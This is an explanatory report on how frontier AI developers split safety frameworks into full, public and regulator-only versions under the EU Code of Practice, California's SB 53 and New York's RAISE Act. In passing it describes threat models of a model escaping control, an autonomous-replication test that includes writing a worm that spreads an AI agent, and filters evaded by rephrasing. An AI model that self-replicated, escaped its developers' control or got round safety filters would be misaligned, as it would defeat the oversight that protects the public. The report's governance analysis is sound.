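# Public and regulator-only versions of frontier AI safety frameworks

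## What a safety framework contains and who may read it

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI models explains how it will look for severe risks in those models and what it will do when it finds them. Developers began writing these documents voluntarily in 2023. The EU has since included them in its Code of Practice, which developers can sign as one way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to have a framework. Both statutes define a large frontier developer as a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

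A developer can approve one version of its framework internally (the full version) and post a different one online (the public version). It may also share some passages only with a public authority (the regulator-only version). How much this division matters depends on what the framework contains and who wants to read it.

### The parts of a framework

California's SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight,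 or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) uses the wider term "systemic risk", which also covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds. A threshold is a capability, specified in advance, that requires the developer to act if a model reaches it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025), a template from a non-profit that tests AI models, uses the example of a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks autonomously, at no more than the cost of hiring human experts. To make that measurable, the template sets the threshold at solving, with 50% reliability, attack challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Under the Code, risk tiers must be measurable in this way,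 and at least one tier for each risk must lie beyond what the model can already do.

Evaluations test whether a model has crossed a threshold. A framework must specify when and how to run them. METR's November 2025 draft proposes light tests each time effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubles, after each later phase of training, and before the model gets new tools, with a full assessment before release. Because testers can fail to draw out everything a model can do, signatories of the Code must also build in a safety margin.

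Crossing a threshold is supposed to trigger safeguards. Some change the model or limit its use, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and monitoring what users ask. In METR's cyber example, the developer must verify customers' identities before giving them access to the advanced attack capabilities. METR warns that its sample measures may not be enough for the risk.

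Signatories also have to name the attackers they mean to protect their model weights from. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. For attackers who are neither insiders nor states, Samwald and colleagues give an unusually concrete benchmark of about ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on an attack.

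A safety framework also sets out decision rights, meaning who may approve a release and who may stop one. Without rules of this kind, somebody can choose to ignore a threshold. Under the Code, signatories may proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. The Code also suggests that a board committee oversee risk management and that the executive who monitors it have no responsibility for building the product.

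Finally, a framework needs a procedure for revising it. In California, a large frontier developer must review the document at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Signatories of the Code keep a changelog. They must also estimate when a model will pass the highest tier that any of their models has reached. That estimate is useful to a regulator, but a company might well prefer to keep it from competitors.

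### Three documents that are not the framework

A framework is a standing policy that covers models that do not exist yet. The EU Code's Model Report applies that policy to one model. In it, the developer justifies its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, describes the safeguards in place, and provides all evaluation results relevant to those risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these developers, receives the report by the time the model goes on the market or, in some cases, up to 15 business days later.

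California and New York require developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Much of the report is basic information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and explain the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may put all this in a system card, the longer technical document that companies often publish with a model.

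Developers send an incident report to the authorities after an event such as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised or a loss of control that injures someone. California requires the report within 15 days of discovery. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it within 72 hours of when the developer determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred. The Code's deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. Both states exempt these reports from their public-records laws.

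These documents are easy to confuse because companies tend to publish several of them at once. A system card reports a model's test scores, but a reader needs the framework to know which scores would have stopped the release. Even a framework with excellent thresholds is not evidence that any particular model stayed below them.

### Who reads it, and what they can do

Members of the public can hold a company to its promises, at least the specific ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which preceded SB 53, argued that transparency helps consumers, the public and policymakers make better-informed decisions, and paired it with independent verification under the motto "trust but verify". A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as a very light-touch bill that uses transparency to secure safety and accountability. This approach relies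 heavily on outside readers, who have limited powers. Anyone in California may report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under New York's RAISE Act, only the state can sue a developer.

Customers have a narrower interest in the framework. A hospital or bank that builds a product on someone else's model can use it to check whether, and under what conditions, the developer might restrict or withdraw that model. The customer can also ask for contractual assurances on points the public version leaves vague. In the EU, businesses that build on a model can request separate technical documentation, which signatories to the Code of Practice should normally supply within 14 days, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

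Researchers use published frameworks to compare companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), for example, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the Code's measures on decision-making and responsibility. Researchers can score only what is published, so a company with a strict release procedure in a confidential annex may look no better than a company with no procedure.

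Regulators can do more, though how much depends on which documents they receive. The AI Office receives the full version, can check it against the Model Report, and can ask for the developer's records of key decisions. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. The two states rely on penalties. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a developer's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation. Neither state has developers routinely file the full version, but the state offices do receive an internal-use risk summary, a confidential account of the catastrophic risks from a developer's use of its own models inside the company.

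Contracted reviewers are outsiders whom a developer lets in on agreed terms. They may test a model, inspect its security or read the confidential text, so they can check whether practice matches the written policy, which the public cannot do from a website. Under the Code, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, signatories give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. A developer may not normally delay publication of those evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. California does not require an annual outside audit. SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the legislature left that provision out of SB 53. A developer there need only describe its approach to using third parties.

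### Reasons for withholding text

SB 53 allows a developer to make necessary redactions on any of five grounds, and the RAISE Act lists the same five. A developer could have a reasonable use for each.

- A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A developer could remove an unpublished training technique from its account of how it tests models, because a competitor could copy the technique.
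- The developer's own cybersecurity would justify removing the names of the systems that store model weights, or the steps by which an employee gains access to them.
- On public-safety grounds a developer could hide the exact rules by which a filter recognises questions about biological weapons. Someone who knew the rules could phrase a question to get past them.
- National security could cover a test of nuclear-weapons knowledge that the developer designed with a government agency, if the questions would show which facts the government regards as sensitive.
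- Other federal or state laws may forbid publication outright. If a developer illustrated its incident procedure with a real case involving a patient's medical records, health-privacy law could require it to remove the identifying details.

The Code has two broader grounds for removing material from a public summary: keeping safeguards effective and protecting sensitive commercial information.

These reasons differ in whom they protect. Trade secrecy protects the company, so outside readers have some reason to be suspicious of it. The public-safety reason protects everyone, including readers who cannot see the text. Cybersecurity is probably the hardest case, because the details an independent expert would need to judge whether the weights are secure are often the ones a thief would want. Showing the text to a regulator or a trusted reviewer might solve that problem, but publishing more of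 it does not.

### Redaction, summary and omission

A detail can be missing from a public version in three ways, and METR's cyber threshold illustrates how they differ. Suppose a developer's full version contains both of the threshold's numbers, 50% reliability and eight hours of expert work.

If the developer redacts the numbers, the rest of the sentence remains, with visible gaps. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can't see the threshold, but they can tell that one exists and that the developer chose to withhold it, so a journalist or legislator can ask about that choice.

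If the developer summarises instead, it might write that it applies stronger protections to models capable of serious cyberattacks. This is accurate, but a reader could not tell from it that the full version contains numbers. The Code provides for a summary "with removals" but does not require signatories to mark them.

The last possibility is omission, where the developer never settled on any numbers. Its published sentence could then match the summary word for word. An outside reader cannot tell whether a company withheld its threshold or never had one, but an official with the full version can.

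Because only redactions have to be marked, a developer in the American states that would rather not explain one has an incentive to write a vaguer framework in the first place. The statutes limit this to some extent. SB 53 lists ten matters that every framework must address, from thresholds to the internal use of models, and the RAISE Act requires the developer to describe how it handles them "in detail". Both laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. But a framework can cover all ten matters in general terms without saying anything false, and the developer can keep the more operational instructions in internal manuals that it does not treat as part of the framework.

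### The three sets of rules

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The Code is voluntary, so the EU dates below are for the AI Act duties it helps developers meet. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect at the start of 2026. New York's law takes effect in a few weeks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, with a start date of 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

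| Rules | Dates of application | What the public receives | What the regulator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 August 2025 for new models, with enforcement from 2 August 2026; 2 August 2027 for models released before August 2025 | Summarised versions of the framework and Model Reports, if and insofar as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | AI Office: the full version within five business days of its approval, Model Reports and incident reports |
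| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The framework and transparency reports, with any redactions described and justified | Office of Emergency Services: internal-use risk summaries, by default every three months, and incident reports; no routine copy of the full version |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The framework, described "in detail", and transparency reports, with the same redaction rule | An office in the Department of Financial Services: internal-use risk summaries, by default every three months, incident reports and a statement of ownership and contacts; no routine copy of the full version |

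## Voluntary publication and the first redaction rules, 2023 to 2024

Anthropic (2023) published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, when no law required one. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later versions have replaced all three documents, but the originals still show what the companies chose to publish, and what they described only in general terms, when the choice was entirely theirs.

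### The first frameworks

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, and promised stricter protections at each level. It was unusually open about one threshold, the point at which a model shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. The policy included five sample tasks, with prompts and marking criteria. One was to write a worm that would spread a language-model agent to poorly protected computers on a network. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. An outsider with enough access to the model could have run nearly the same test.

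The policy was much vaguer about biological weapons. Anthropic explained how it would design its tests, starting with who might attempt an attack and which capabilities would help them, but it did not publish its first work on the subject. It planned to share what was "useful and safe" with relevant parties, giving as an example others facing similar deployment decisions, not a government. It described its security measures only at a high level and promised a longer list once the research organisation RAND had published a report on protecting model weights. Anthropic's board would receive test results promptly, and the public would get them after deployment "where possible", sometimes with a delay.

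The British government wanted more companies to publish their policies, so before the AI safety summit it hosted in November 2023, it asked leading developers to describe them in nine areas, including model evaluations and the security of model weights. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) links to answers from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

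OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came out a few weeks after the summit. It rated models from low to critical on four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would not deploy a model that still scored above medium with safeguards in place, or further develop one that scored above high. The framework defined each level in words. For instance, a model posed a medium cybersecurity risk if it made skilled attackers much more productive, perhaps by doubling their speed.

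The framework did not include the tests, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, called it "clearly underspecified" for this reason. The results in its sample scorecard appeared as "X%" and "Y%", which were placeholders rather than redactions, and OpenAI labelled the whole scorecard as illustrative. OpenAI mentioned redactions once, but only in documents for its own staff, because it restricted access to some research inside the company. It promised independent audits of the scorecard, as often as its own advisory group, leadership or board decided. OpenAI later became more open about results, and its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* cited findings it had published with GPT-4o and several later releases.

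Google DeepMind built its framework around "critical capability levels", its name for thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues quote one from a 2025 Google model card, which a model reaches if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. This is more specific than a promise to watch for dangerous cyber capabilities, but it doesn't specify which test result Google treats as evidence of a tenfold reduction.

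### The transparency clause agreed at Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The policy database AGORA reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework on severe risks by the next summit, in France. The UK Government had added more organisations to the list by February 2025.

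In the seventh of the eight commitments, companies agree to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the first six, which cover risk assessment, thresholds, safeguards, procedures for dangerous models, continued investment in all of these, and internal accountability. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive details "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still give a fuller account to trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

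The wording doesn't make clear whether the proportionality test applies to both exceptions or only to the commercial one. Suppose a company does not want to publish the pass mark for its biological-weapons test. If the proportionality test covers only commercial information, the company can withhold the pass mark when publishing it would cause even a slight increase in risk. If it covers both exceptions, the company has to weigh that increase against the benefit of letting biologists check whether the pass mark makes sense. The ambiguity may not have mattered much in practice, because the company did the weighing itself and nobody could overrule it.

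The promise to governments was weaker still. Companies "will" be transparent with the public, but only "should" share the rest with trusted actors, including their home governments (those of the countries where they are headquartered). Nine of the original 16 companies were American, and the others came from Canada, France, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and China. Even if every company had shared everything with its home government, no single government could have compared all 16.

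The clause also did not require a company to mark what it had removed or to keep a complete copy for later inspection. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* called the commitment on public transparency limited simply because the exceptions let companies withhold information. Companies made two other promises without such exceptions. They agreed to give public reasons if they changed their approach, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and frameworks. The words "if at all" meant that a company could keep the second promise by explaining that no outsiders took part.

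### Earlier statements of the idea

The idea that governments should see more than the public predates Seoul. Almost seven months earlier, on the day it released the companies' answers, the UK Government published guidance on what a good safety policy might contain. Under this guidance, developers would give the authorities details of how they assess and reduce risk, and would consider publishing high-level summaries with sensitive details removed. When they released a model, they would give the government the full information and the public a redacted transparency report.

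The guidance was more detailed than the clause that companies later accepted. It recommended redacting commercially sensitive information and anything that exposed a model's weaknesses or helped to spread dangerous capabilities, unless publishing the safety-related details would reduce the risk enough. A company might, for example, publish summary results of a dangerous-capability test but not the techniques it had used to draw the capability out. The guidance also recommended that developers write down their rules for what to share with the public, with governments only, or with nobody, possibly under the supervision of an independent panel of experts. The government also warned that overly strict rules could lead to "excessive opacity".

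None of this was binding. The British government presented the guidance as a set of options and explicitly did not recommend any particular combination of policies. The companies later agreed to a more limited version of the idea at the Seoul summit.

The idea may well be older than the British guidance. After OpenAI declined to reveal the computing power and design behind GPT-4, GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* noted that the heads of AI companies had already offered to share sensitive details with policymakers, and urged the government to accept.

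California legislators were also working on a version before Seoul. They proposed SB 1047 in February 2024, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). An early text, California Legislature's *SB 1047*, would have created a state Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual certification reports and publish summaries of its findings. The legislature later dropped this plan to have officials write the public account, and the version it passed left developers to prepare the public document.

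### SB 1047's redacted copy

The California Legislature passed the final version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) at the end of August 2024. The bill applied mainly to models that used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before starting to train one, a developer had to put in place a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a framework.

- The developer had to publish a redacted copy and send a redacted copy to the attorney general. If it made a material change, it had 30 days to publish and send an updated one.
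- The attorney general could see the full version on request. Any copy the office received was exempt from California's public-records law, so a journalist could not have used that law to get it.
- The developer could redact text only where "reasonably necessary" to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that state or federal law made confidential.
- The developer had to keep the full version for as long as the model was available, plus five years.

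By default, the attorney general would have seen the same redacted version as the public, whereas the British guidance recommended giving governments the complete information from the start. This would have spared the state from storing sensitive documents it might never need, but someone in the attorney general's office would have had to notice a suspicious redaction and ask about it. Unlike the current law, SB 53, the bill did not require developers to describe or justify their redactions, so the office might have had little basis for deciding which ones to question.

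Once it had both copies, the office could have compared them and sued over a redaction that was not reasonably necessary. The main fines applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so the likelier remedy for an unjustified redaction was a court order.

SB 1047 would also have made it harder for developers to avoid redactions by writing vague protocols. The bill required protocols to state their requirements objectively and in enough detail for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. A promise of stronger protections for dangerous models would probably have failed that test. Detail could also have mattered in court, where the quality of a protocol, including how it compared with those of similar developers, would have been relevant to whether a company had taken reasonable care.

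The bill would have required annual outside audits from 2026, a requirement that SB 53 left out. The auditor could have seen unredacted material where the audit required it, and the developer would have had to publish the audit report, with redactions allowed on the same three grounds. If a developer had redacted the pass mark for its biological-weapons test, for example, readers might still have learned from the audit report whether someone who had seen the number thought the company was complying. It is hard to see how the developer could have redacted a bare finding of non-compliance as a trade secret.

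Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no developer published a protocol under it. There is therefore no way to know how much companies would have redacted or how often the attorney general would have asked to see the unredacted text.

### The California Report's argument for publication

The same month, Newsom asked academics and policy experts Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. Bommasani and colleagues published their report in June 2025. They did not endorse any particular bill, but SB 53's findings cite the report. A California Senate press release presented SB 53 as drawing on the report's recommendations and said the bill included disclosure of safety protocols "in redacted form to protect intellectual property".

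The report's evidence of opacity came mostly from the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on how much they disclosed. On average, they earned 47% of the available points for information about risks and 31% for safeguards. The lowest average was 15%, for information about what happens to models after release. Companies had a lot left to disclose, but these scores do not measure how much of any framework was secret, because a company could lose points on information that would never appear in a framework, such as where its training data came from.

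Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should often favour publishing information over disclosing it only to officials, because citizens, journalists and researchers are often the first to notice harm and governments have limited resources. They accepted that a government agency or a certified auditor would sometimes be the right recipient.

They thought the industry's practices were so immature that companies could disclose considerably more without giving up security or competitive advantage. Companies lose little by publishing what competitors already know, and they can give the government more sensitive commercial information if it stores that information securely. Developers can describe risks in general terms, but before publishing a specific vulnerability, they should warn those able to fix it. By that standard, a developer could probably publish a capability threshold but not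 a working method for bypassing its filters. Trade secrets are harder to judge, because a company cannot always be sure what its rivals know and has an incentive to assume they know little.

The report did not treat publication as sufficient. Its main historical examples were tobacco companies, which publicly cast doubt on the evidence that smoking was harmful even though their own research confirmed it, and oil companies, which did much the same with climate projections. Bommasani and colleagues were careful not to accuse AI developers of the same motives. The comparison is a stronger argument for independent access to a company's evidence than for publishing a framework, because a tobacco company could have published an excellent product safety policy and still hidden its research.

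For that reason they wanted outsiders to be able to test models themselves. They noted that companies' terms of service often prohibited such research, and that more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection for it. They also suggested that whistleblower protection might need to cover more than illegal acts. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law.

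## The EU Code of Practice: a full copy for the AI Office and a summary for the public

The EU published its Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Developers that sign it must show the AI Office the full version of their framework but need to publish only a summary, if anything. The California report had argued a month earlier for nearly the reverse, saying that policy should often favour publication over disclosure to officials alone. The Code's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald et al.) sets out these duties in numbered measures.

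### What the AI Office sees without asking

Measure 1.1 lists what a framework must contain. The developer has to describe and justify its risk tiers and explain how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. In METR's cyber example, the AI Office should therefore see both of the threshold's numbers. The framework must also cover:

- the points in a model's development and use at which the developer will run extra, lighter tests, and its reasons for choosing them
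- the safeguards it would need once a model reaches each tier
- its forecasts of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far, with the assumptions and uncertainties behind them
- whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead with a model, and by what process
- who in the company is responsible for which part of managing risk
- how the company will update the framework and approve the new text

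Even the full version may be fairly general. Measure 1.1 requires only a "high-level description" of the safeguards at each tier and of the developer's overall risk management. A developer could tell the AI Office that it filters questions about biological weapons, leave out the filter's rules, and still truthfully call the document unredacted.

A developer must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before releasing that model. Under Measure 1.4, it must then give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework within five business days. If the developer keeps to this timetable, officials have the framework for about a week before release. They do not have to approve it, and the developer does not have to wait for their comments.

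The five days start when the company has approved the framework through its own procedure. Earlier drafts, which might show that someone proposed a stricter threshold and was overruled, stay inside the company unless the AI Office asks for them.

The same seems to be true of the framework assessments, which are more important. At least once a year, signatories must assess whether their framework is still adequate and whether they have followed it, and record every departure from it with the reasons. Measure 1.4 covers the framework and its updates but does not mention these assessments. This is a strange omission from the automatic disclosures, because a regulator would probably learn more from a company's list of the times it broke its own rules than from the rules themselves.

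Most of the detail is in the Model Reports. The developer must justify its conclusion that a model's risks are acceptable and name the conditions under which that conclusion would no longer hold. It must also describe the limitations of its safeguards, all its security measures, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months. Finally, it must report anything that materially changes the risks from AI more broadly, which can include findings that would be valuable to competitors. One of the Code's examples is a scaling law (a regular relationship between, for instance, computing power and a model's performance) that suggests a new way to make models more capable.

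Measure 7.7 requires developers to supply Model Reports without redactions, except those required by national security laws that apply to them. Suppose an American developer uses classified material to test a model's answers about nuclear weapons. If US secrecy law forbids sending the results to the AI Office, the developer may remove them. It may not remove results because they are embarrassing or commercially valuable. The Code partly addresses this gap by listing "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among the possible test methods, so the developer could report how the model did on an unclassified substitute. Officials would still have trouble checking whether the law required a particular redaction, since the evidence might also be secret.

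Measure 1.4 has no exception for national security. Presumably the drafters thought that a general policy would rarely need to include classified details.

### Records the AI Office has to ask for

Measure 10.1 covers documents that signatories must keep for at least ten years after the model's release but need not send. They include detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how the developer builds it into products, the evaluations and their results, and the safeguards. The AI Office could ask for the rules of the biological-weapons filter under this measure.

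Signatories must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management and of their reasons for choosing one method over another. They need not store this information in one place, and may compile it when the AI Office asks. This saves work, but a company that writes up a decision months later, in response to a request from the AI Office, may make the decision look more orderly than it was.

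Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that this kind of information is what the regulator most lacks. A safety claim depends on judgements about what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and she says that nobody compels developers to disclose these judgements as decisions. This is somewhat overstated for signatories, because a Model Report must explain how the developer decided to proceed, and Measure 10.1 covers the other important decisions. But the Code prescribes no common format, so an official comparing when two companies stopped testing may have to rely on two very different documents. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without telling developers how to decide.

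### When the public gets a summary

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summarised version of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". This condition determines both whether a developer must publish anything and how much it must publish.

The Code does not define "necessary", so what a developer has to publish depends on how the word is read. On a strict reading, publication is necessary only when nobody could assess or reduce a risk without it. A developer could argue that this almost never happens, because the AI Office already has the full version. On a looser reading, publication is necessary when it would meaningfully help people assess or reduce a risk. For instance, biologists who read a summary might notice that a company's test measures the wrong skill.

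The looser reading of Measure 10.2 fits the text better. The measure exempts developers whose models all count as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model, and this exemption would have little point if the duty to publish hardly ever arose. The Code's recitals also recognise the importance of involving civil society and academics in understanding what models do. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of a different part of the Code, interprets the text partly by the EU-law principle of *effet utile*, which favours readings that give a rule practical effect. That principle would count against reading Measure 10.2 so strictly that nobody ever had to publish.

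But the analysis also applies the principle of proportionality, which a developer could appeal to. The developer could add that the drafters wrote unconditional duties when they wanted to. For example, signatories must publish their criteria for selecting outside evaluators, with no test of necessity. So the necessity condition must rule out some publication, though it should not rule out nearly all of it.

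The developer initially judges what publication is necessary, because the Code doesn't assign that judgment to anyone else. The developer does not have to announce or explain a decision not to publish. The AI Office could ask for the reasoning as a "key decision" under Measure 10.1. If it disagreed, it would have to show that publication was part of the developer's duty to manage risk, because the AI Act contains no duty to publish a framework.

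A developer that publishes a summary has wide discretion over its contents. The summary of a Model Report must at least include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and of the safeguards. The Code sets no such minimum for the summary of a framework, which could therefore leave out the thresholds. Measure 10.2 also sets no deadline for publication.

Developers also do not have to mark or explain what they remove for security or commercial reasons. Under the Seoul commitments, companies at least agreed to weigh commercial secrecy against the benefit to society, but Measure 10.2 does not include that test.

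The Code is stronger in one respect than California's vetoed SB 1047, which by default would have given the attorney general the same redacted copy as the public. The AI Office can compare a public summary with the full version at any time, so it could notice if a company had described a vague promise as a firm limit. The Code does not require the office to make this comparison or to tell the public what it finds.

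### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

The exemption relies on comparing a new model with a "safe reference model". The developer must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The reference model must also either have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published.

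The new model then has to meet three conditions for each risk. First, the developer does not foresee any materially different way the harm could happen. Second, the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially raise the risk. Third, the developer does not know of any difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

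A developer that releases a powerful model and, three months later, a cheaper one that does worse on every test would probably not have to publish a summary of the cheaper model's report. It would still have to consider publishing a summary of its framework, because the exemption for framework summaries applies only if all its models qualify. A company whose latest model is its most capable yet will usually fail the benchmark test. It could use a competitor's stronger model for comparison only if it had enough information, including access to the weights, to carry out the full risk assessment on that model.

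The exemption should therefore help companies behind the frontier more than those at it. Its weak point is that a model released before 10 July 2025 can be the standard of comparison even if it never went through the Code's assessment. The developer has to justify the comparison in the Model Report, so the AI Office can challenge it, but the public may never learn that the developer relied on an exemption.

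### How the publication rule changed during drafting

The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, had a separate commitment on public transparency. Signatories would have published information relevant to the public's understanding of systemic risks, where this was necessary to assess and mitigate those risks effectively. The final text combines publication and record-keeping in one commitment and drops the reference to public understanding. A developer can now decide what to put in a summary without considering whether it would inform an outside reader.

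Members of the European Parliament objected that the drafters had cut public transparency late in the process. The March text did have a separate commitment to public transparency, with a stated purpose, and the July text dropped both. But the largest loophole, requiring publication only where necessary, was already in the March text.

The drafters gave no specific reason for the change. Their statement accompanying the final text, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, mentions "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but doesn't connect either to publication. One constraint was probably the AI Act itself, since the Code is a way of complying with it. The two articles the Code cites as the basis for this commitment concern technical documentation for the authorities and the management of systemic risk, and neither requires a developer to publish its framework. By requiring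 publication only where it helps to manage risk, the drafters could connect it to a duty in the Act.

Companies had pressed for confidentiality. When Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code, it warned that requirements that exposed trade secrets could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. This is a good argument for keeping much of a Model Report private, because the report can include new training techniques and six months of product plans. Companies may also write more candidly for a regulator than for their competitors and critics. The trade-secret argument is much weaker for frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all been publishing theirs voluntarily and continued to compete.

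### What signing changes

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance with the AI Act. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. But under the Code's terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

The Commission's list of signatories also includes Amazon, Cohere, IBM and Mistral AI, but not Meta. Not every signatory must write a framework, because the safety chapter applies only to companies with the most advanced models, which the drafters assumed would number about five to 15. However, the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the drafters warned that hundreds of models might exceed this within a few years.

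A developer that has not signed is still bound by the Act. If its model poses systemic risk, it must:

- notify the Commission of the model
- evaluate the model and reduce its systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack
- keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request
- show the Commission by some other adequate means that it complies

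The Act does not require a document called a framework, so the rule about unredacted access within five days does not apply to a non-signatory. The company would still have to explain its risk management to the Commission, and a framework is the obvious way to do it. The main differences are timing and who takes the first step, since signatories routinely send officials their frameworks, while officials may have to know what to ask a non-signatory for.

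Whether a developer signs the Code makes less difference to the public than it appears to. EU law doesn't require non-signatories to publish even a summary of their frameworks, and signatories may interpret their obligation to publish one narrowly. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that all developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. These summaries reveal little about how a company handles dangerous capabilities.

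### The AI Office's powers and its first requests

For the Code's first year, the AI Office could only engage with developers informally and could not force anyone to comply, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

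The EU had amended the AI Act shortly before. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the changes, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models began on schedule.

The AI Office has a small staff for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026. A year earlier, the Code's drafters had recommended 100 people for the AI safety unit alone, and had worried that nobody in the office had time to follow developments at the frontier. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts now supports the office. But it takes a long time to read a full framework closely and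 compare it with Model Reports and a public summary, and the same staff will also have to deal with incidents.

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties to manage that risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how companies would stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored use after release.

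A signatory's framework and Model Reports should already cover much of this. The AI Office may have asked anyway because some recipients had not signed, because the documents it had were too general, or because it wanted evidence of what companies did in practice. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, so it is hard to tell which of these reasons applied. She said only that the Commission had not written to every developer, because it had been in close contact with some of them for months.

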